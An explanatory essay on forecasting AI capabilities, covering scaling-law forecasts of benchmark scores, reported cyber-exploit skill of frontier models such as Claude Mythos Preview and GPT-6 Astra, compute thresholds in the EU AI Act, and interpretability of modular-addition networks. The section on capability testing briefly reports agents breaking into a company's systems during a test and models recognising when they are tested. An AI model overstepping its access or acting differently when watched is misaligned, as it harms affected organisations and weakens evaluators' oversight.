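Suppose a small model has an average of 3, and every tenfold increase in computation halves that average. The last column shows the average converted back into a typical pass rate.

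| Computation | Average of −log(pass rate) | Typical pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.375 | 69 |

A model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds can therefore lie on the same smooth curve. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. It recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended, using only information available before training began.

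OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI charted. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast relied on the logarithm of the pass rate, and a model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm. This rule excluded the hardest problems, which small models never solved. A new ability would show up on those problems, so the forecast covered the part of the test where surprises were least likely.

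OpenAI reports no forecast of GPT-4's usual HumanEval score, which is the percentage of the full problem set it solved. GPT-4 solved 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reports no forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one entry, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the curve would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it did well. OpenAI cited this result as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

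### From loss to multiple-choice scores

Many of the tests developers use are multiple-choice, and forecasts of loss are a poor guide to scores on them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the calculation from loss to score to find the step where the relationship breaks down, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice tests.

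1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is the loss on that question, with the sign reversed.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The model gets a point if the right answer has the highest probability of the listed options.

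At each step, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with the amount of training computation. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions after the first step. The second step didn't change this, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, the share dropped to 40%, and the fourth step reduced it further.

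The third step does most of the damage because it brings in the wrong answers. Here is an invented question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the other two, together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Right answer's share of the total | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Result | correct | wrong |

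The larger model gives the right answer three times the probability, as a scaling law might predict, but it now gets the question wrong. It may only have learned what plausible answers look like. Forecasting the result would also require knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one.

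Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the changes don't cancel out. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score, which had smoothed out some jumps in the debate over emergence, didn't help either, because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting every option of every question separately, though they don't know whether anyone can do this accurately enough.

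Their experiment specifically explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. HumanEval has no list of wrong answers to compare with the right one, which may be one reason OpenAI's forecast worked.

### How often the trends are regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common predictable tasks are, using results from a 2024 study that had trained many models and tested them on 46 tasks. It counted a task as predictable if a simple transformation of the loss made the scores follow a straight line. Eighteen tasks, or 39%, met this test. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much, or showed no trend.

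The share would probably differ for other models and tests, because the trends depended heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in both the first study and a second one. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a regular trend in the second study but not in the first, which used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

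The relationship between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on two different web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on a sentence-completion test when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On another test, switching the text reversed which collection looked better.

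Lourie and colleagues describe these as problems with current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of them. Several teams have since tried to do so.

### Fitting the scores directly

Most forecasters had worked in two stages, predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple, argue that errors build up over the two stages. They skipped the loss and fitted a power law to the score, *Q*:

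−log(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing. If chance is 25%, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%.

The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law for models with 20 tokens per parameter. They then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any in the fit. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

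This result is better than the 39% figure suggests, but the forecasts did not extrapolate far, and the team excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Like OpenAI's method, the team's method needs small models that can already do some of the task.

### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to a good step in the solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this idea to get information from models with very low scores. They gave each model a full solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and recorded how well it predicted each token. One of their measures counts how often the model's top prediction matches the token in the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. They calculated 80 such measures and combined them into a single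 score.

They tested this on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They chose the combination using four of the benchmarks and some of the models, then used it to rank all the models on the other two benchmarks. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave only 0.36.

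Ranking finished models is easier than forecasting the score of an unfinished one. Patel and colleagues also tried forecasting, extending curves from early in training to a point with 18 times as much computation. Their reported error was about half that of existing methods.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a coming jump

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took on the harder question of whether anyone can predict when a future model will start to succeed at a task on which every existing model scores at chance.

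They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models started to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in their development, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point earlier still. That suggested a way to work backwards:

1. Take copies of a model saved at different moments during training, all of which score at chance with ordinary prompts.
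2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, and find the loss at which success begins for each amount.
3. Fit a curve to these starting points.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which an ordinary model will start to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and the MMLU exam, on which stronger open models had already passed the starting point. Their forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. Some succeeded using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the starting point.

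An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in computation. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, quadrupling Chinchilla's computation would lower its loss by only about 0.03, so at that size a forecast that missed by 0.1 could be wrong about the necessary computation by far more than a factor of four. Loss falls faster in smaller models, so the same miss would mean a smaller error in computation for the models Snell and colleagues used, which had 3 to 13 billion parameters. The method also forecasts only when improvement begins, not how high the score will go.

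### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier instead of training the models further. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. They could adjust the strength of the hint, *H*, from zero upwards.

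Scores rose smoothly with the hint, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their law is

score = *S*(*p* × log *C* + *q* × *H* + *r*)

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *p*, *q* and *r* are fitted constants. Suppose the sum in brackets is −6 for a small model without a hint. The score is then 0.25%, which is hard to tell apart from zero. If a strong hint adds 4.5, the score becomes 18%, which is easy to measure. Comparing several small models with hints shows how much each tenfold increase in computation adds. If it adds 1.5, a model with a thousand times the computation should reach the same 18% without any hint.

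One test used Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way at different sizes. Using hints, the researchers forecast the largest model's score on GSM8K to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The true score was 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the smaller models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

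With the stronger model's help, forecasts from nine sets of Delphi models were off by an average of 3.3 points, but the average rose to 10.2 when the researchers used only one training run at each size. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues point out that these will be harder to get as tests become more difficult. They also note that Delphi was the only one of their five model families built for studying the effect of scale.

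The newer tests differ too much to rank the methods fairly, but the distances and errors give a rough idea of what each method can do.

| Method | Extra computation in the forecast | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fit to scores | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Expert solutions | 18 times | about half that of other methods |
| Fine-tuning | up to 4 times, in some cases | within 0.1 of the loss at which success begins |
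| Hints, on GSM8K with Delphi | 1,000 times | within 3 points |

All of these forecasts were made after the models had been trained. The researchers left the results of finished models out of their calculations, then checked the forecasts against them. This is a reasonable test, but it leaves more room to choose a method that happens to work than OpenAI had with GPT-4, whose results did not yet exist.

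### Loss, known tests and unknown capabilities

"Predicting what a model will be able to do" can mean forecasting three quite different things.

Developers can forecast the first, the loss, over a very long range if they train their models consistently. GPT-4 is good evidence of this.

The second is the score on a test that already exists. The evidence here is mixed but improving. The 2025 finding that most trends were irregular came from fitting simple curves to the loss, and newer methods do better by collecting more information from small models. Their forecasts still apply only to a particular way of giving the test. Worked examples in the prompt roughly tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, so even a perfect forecast of its score with ordinary prompts would have been far too low for anyone who included such examples.

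The third is a capability that nobody has thought to test, and none of these methods can forecast it. Direct fits need earlier scores, and the other methods need task data or worked solutions, so somebody has to name the task first. A forecast of the loss also doesn't identify the new things the model will do.

Developers can shrink this third category by testing for more capabilities. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. This would help most with dangers people already have in mind, such as models helping someone make weapons or break into computers. Even then, someone has to choose tasks that capture the danger, and a model may be capable of a harder version of a task than the one tested.

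## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill found in testing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill at computer security as the main reason. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model for this skill, and calls it "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

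A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are different skills, and the evidence of a leap is much stronger for building exploits.

### The test results

One test used flaws that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway to another 29. Firefox's makers had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

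Another test graded how badly a model could make a program fail, from a basic crash (tier 1) to the model taking complete control of it (tier 5). Each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects.

| Severity | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
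| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The count in the lowest tiers roughly doubled, while the count for complete control rose from zero to ten. This resembles the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to all-or-nothing scoring, and the same effect may partly explain the Firefox result. If an exploit takes five independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 35% to 85% would raise the share of complete exploits from 0.5% to 44%, though the improvement in each step would itself be large.

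A newer benchmark, ExploitBench, scores 16 separate stages of building an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the benchmark's 41 known flaws. No other model reached that level on any of the flaws with the standard software, although some had begun to reach the middle stages. A record of those partial successes might have helped forecasters, but the benchmark came out after Mythos Preview.

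A model can sometimes pass tests on known security flaws by remembering a published solution. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview search for flaws that nobody had reported, and it found some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was 27 years old. Anthropic counted thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, based mostly on the model's own ratings. Human reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89%. Because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, Anthropic kept most of the details secret, so outsiders could not yet check most of the findings.

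The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version was better at it. But the later version also completed a second, harder simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before.

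Both simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How unexpected the skill was

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's statement that it didn't explicitly train the model to hack. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

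Even if the statement is accurate, hacking is close to skills that Anthropic did want. A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how the program goes wrong. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require training a second model with, for example, much less code, which would be very expensive at this size.

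Anthropic also had some warning. Early signs in training suggested the model would have very strong general abilities, so the company held a 24-hour safety review before making an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February. But its models had been weak at exploits until very recently. In March Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

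#### AISI's trend

AISI was already tracking rapid growth in models' hacking skill. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

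growth = 2^(months passed / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

Six months of growth would raise Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 16 minutes to 27 at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. The six longest tasks in AISI's collection take experts between 8 and 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which would make these projections too low, but probably not by enough to account for Mythos Preview's results.

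AISI warns that its curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction. The curve is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them would still have put the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even a doubling time of 4.1 months would give a horizon of only 44 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether the two results were an isolated break or the start of faster growth.

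#### The sceptics

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

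The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its model for this work, so part of the rise may come from more searching. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

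The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. The article also mentions critics who called the restricted release overblown or a publicity move.

Anyone following these measurements could have expected models to get better at hacking in 2026, but even professional evaluators could not tell from the trends how large the improvement would be.

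#### A forecast that failed

AISI later predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a harder simulation that took it five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulated network had stronger security than the earlier one, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in.

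As caveats, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and that no security team was responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This advantage may have made the forecast look worse than it was, although GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed. AISI's earlier forecasts that year were also too low, and progress kept outpacing them even as AISI raised them, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports.

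### Holding back the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could benefit more in the short run if companies release the models carelessly.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected this head start to end within 6 to 12 months, as models of similar ability became widely available. On security tasks, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

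Anthropic decided to hold the model back after seeing the results of the security tests. The system card states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic made two products from one base model, Mythos 5.2 for selected partners and Fable 5.2 for the public. Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards that detect high-risk security work and switch to an older model. By 1 December, vetted security teams in the US public sector could also use Mythos 5.2, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). By then, some participants in the earlier restricted programme had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws, but Anthropic did not publish how serious they were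 or how many had been fixed.

### OpenAI's critical threshold

OpenAI did have a formal threshold for hacking skill. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

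On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level, as ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It tightened security and paused some internal work because of this possibility. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that Astra had reached that level and was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

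In between, OpenAI had tested Astra on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. Astra might have seen the software flaws it was tested on in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

Although Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI released it after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and limited the most advanced security functions to a group of testers. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection to catch forbidden requests that the model doesn't refuse. In November, OpenAI also rated a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it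 only to approved users, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many", so applying it requires judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real systems and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail against the toughest targets.

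### Testing capabilities

Company frameworks like OpenAI's rely on tests during or after training because there has to be a model to test. Developers can use smaller models to forecast a larger model's loss, but they have no reliable way to forecast a skill like hacking.

The main argument for capability tests is that they measure what people are worried about. They can reveal skills that nobody planned and show that one model is much more dangerous than the one before it, as the Firefox test did. They also let a company match its safeguards to the actual danger.

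One argument against relying on tests is that they come late. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

A low score is also hard to trust, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. In AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Under a voluntary framework, the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold and decides whether the model has reached it.

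OpenAI has tried to deal with the delay by testing earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate checks for training, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Earlier tests leave less time for an unknown skill to do damage, but they can't reveal one before training starts.

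### Counting computation

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
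|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Invented example | 500 billion | 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 150% |

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Lawmakers used computation as a stand-in for capabilities because they can't measure what a model can do before it exists. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply. Regulators can check the figure against records without first agreeing on which skills are dangerous. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. A high threshold spares most small developers the extra duties.

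The drawback is that training computation only loosely predicts any particular skill. The mid-sized PaLM model, for example, used less training computation than GPT-3 but beat it on some tasks. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. Training computation also doesn't account for what happens after training. Mythos Preview got further in AISI's simulation when it could use more tokens, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 pose different risks although they share a base model.

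The Act addresses some of these problems. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as systemic risks or change the threshold itself. But a single threshold can't distinguish between two models that are both above it, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview probably are.

The Act mainly uses the amount of training computation to decide which developers must test their models, and relies on the tests to find dangerous skills. This makes sense because the amount of computation is known early, while the tests give more specific information. From the computation alone, Anthropic could have known before training that Mythos Preview would need careful testing, but not that it would be so good at building exploits.

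## Modular addition: a small network explained

Tests showed that Mythos Preview could build exploits, but not how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computation inside a trained network. Their most complete results come from networks far smaller than any chatbot. One such network, a single-layer transformer, adds two whole numbers and starts again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and people do it with 12 instead of 113 when they add hours on a clock.

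In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

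### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters. It places each number on a circle and adds angles:

1. The embedding table turns the two inputs into the cosines and sines of two angles, *A* and *B*.
2. Attention and the feed-forward network combine these to get the cosine and sine of *A* + *B*.
3. Each possible answer has an angle *C* of its own, and its score is highest when *C* matches *A* + *B*.

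The second and third steps use formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* × cos *B* + cos *A* × sin *B*

score = cos(*A* + *B*) × cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) × sin *C* = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, and the method gets there like this.

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
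|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Sum, from the formulas | 90° | 0 | 1 |

The answer 3, at 90°, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles. On each, moving from one number to the next covers a different fraction of a full turn: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. These numerators are called frequencies. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 totals about 1.4.

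### Checking the explanation

The parameters contain the waves that this account requires. The embedding table has only six significant frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The grid that turns the feed-forward network's results into scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

The numbers the network computes for particular inputs also fit this explanation. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per circle, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward network, 433 each mostly follow a single frequency.

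Such patterns could still be by-products of some other method. Nanda and colleagues got better evidence from ablations, in which they altered the trained network and measured its loss on the test pairs.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with the formulas fitted to them | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
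| Remove the ten waves from the feed-forward network's results | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten waves. Removing everything that should be irrelevant according to this account improved the predictions. Four more training runs produced the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

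### Progress before the jump

Knowing the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also study how the network developed its method during training. They calculated one loss using only the five frequencies, and a second loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies. If the second loss is low, the network must be relying on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | Loss with the frequencies removed | Loss with only the frequencies | Ordinary test loss |
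|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circles while its test results hardly changed. The sudden improvement came in the last phase, when it shed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with its answers to new pairs. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, probably caused this, because the circles need smaller parameters than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never generalised. When they had enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

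This jump also appeared in the test loss, unlike the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to all-or-nothing marking. The underlying progress was still gradual, but only someone who understood the mechanism could have measured it.

This explains how a mechanism arose in training, which is separate from explaining how the finished network adds. It isn't a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by analysing the finished network, and the timing of the jump varied between runs. They also tried a measure that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but using it in advance would still require knowing that the network would use circles. They acknowledged that they had no theory of when the jump would happen.

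### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks would learn the same method. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention that always weighted every position equally. Their main examples were one network of each type, both with perfect accuracy. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they called the Clock, and that the other used a different method, the Pizza.

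The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the first input by numbers that depend on the second. Attention can do this because its weights and its values both depend on the input. Attention with fixed weights can only add or average, so the Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68). Both pairs add up to 3, and every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same diagonal line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is on. The answer is the same at either end of the line, so the calculation can use absolute values, which two units can compute, as in the minus-sign network.

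The Pizza has a weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are 12 and 2. More generally, the score gets smaller as the inputs get further apart:

Pizza score = |cos((*A* − *B*) / 2)| × Clock score

The first factor is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

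They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the switch to the Clock was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. A modest change of settings could therefore lead a network to learn a different method with the same accuracy.

Many networks solved the task differently. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later work to explain how those networks add. They used a strict standard for a circle, which may explain why *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circles as a regular finding across studies of this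 task.

#### The same algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. In hundreds of trained networks, they examined the numbers that enter the feed-forward units, just before the cut-off at zero. These numbers should trace a circle if a network used the Clock, because every pair of inputs with the same sum would land on the same point, and fill a disc if it used the Pizza.

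They found discs in both kinds of network, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. This also casts doubt on part of Nanda and colleagues' account. Some of the same researchers had found earlier, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that units in the first layer respond to a wave in one input plus a wave in the other, rather than to products of waves.

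The design did matter in one comparison, where networks that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same algorithm, because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc.

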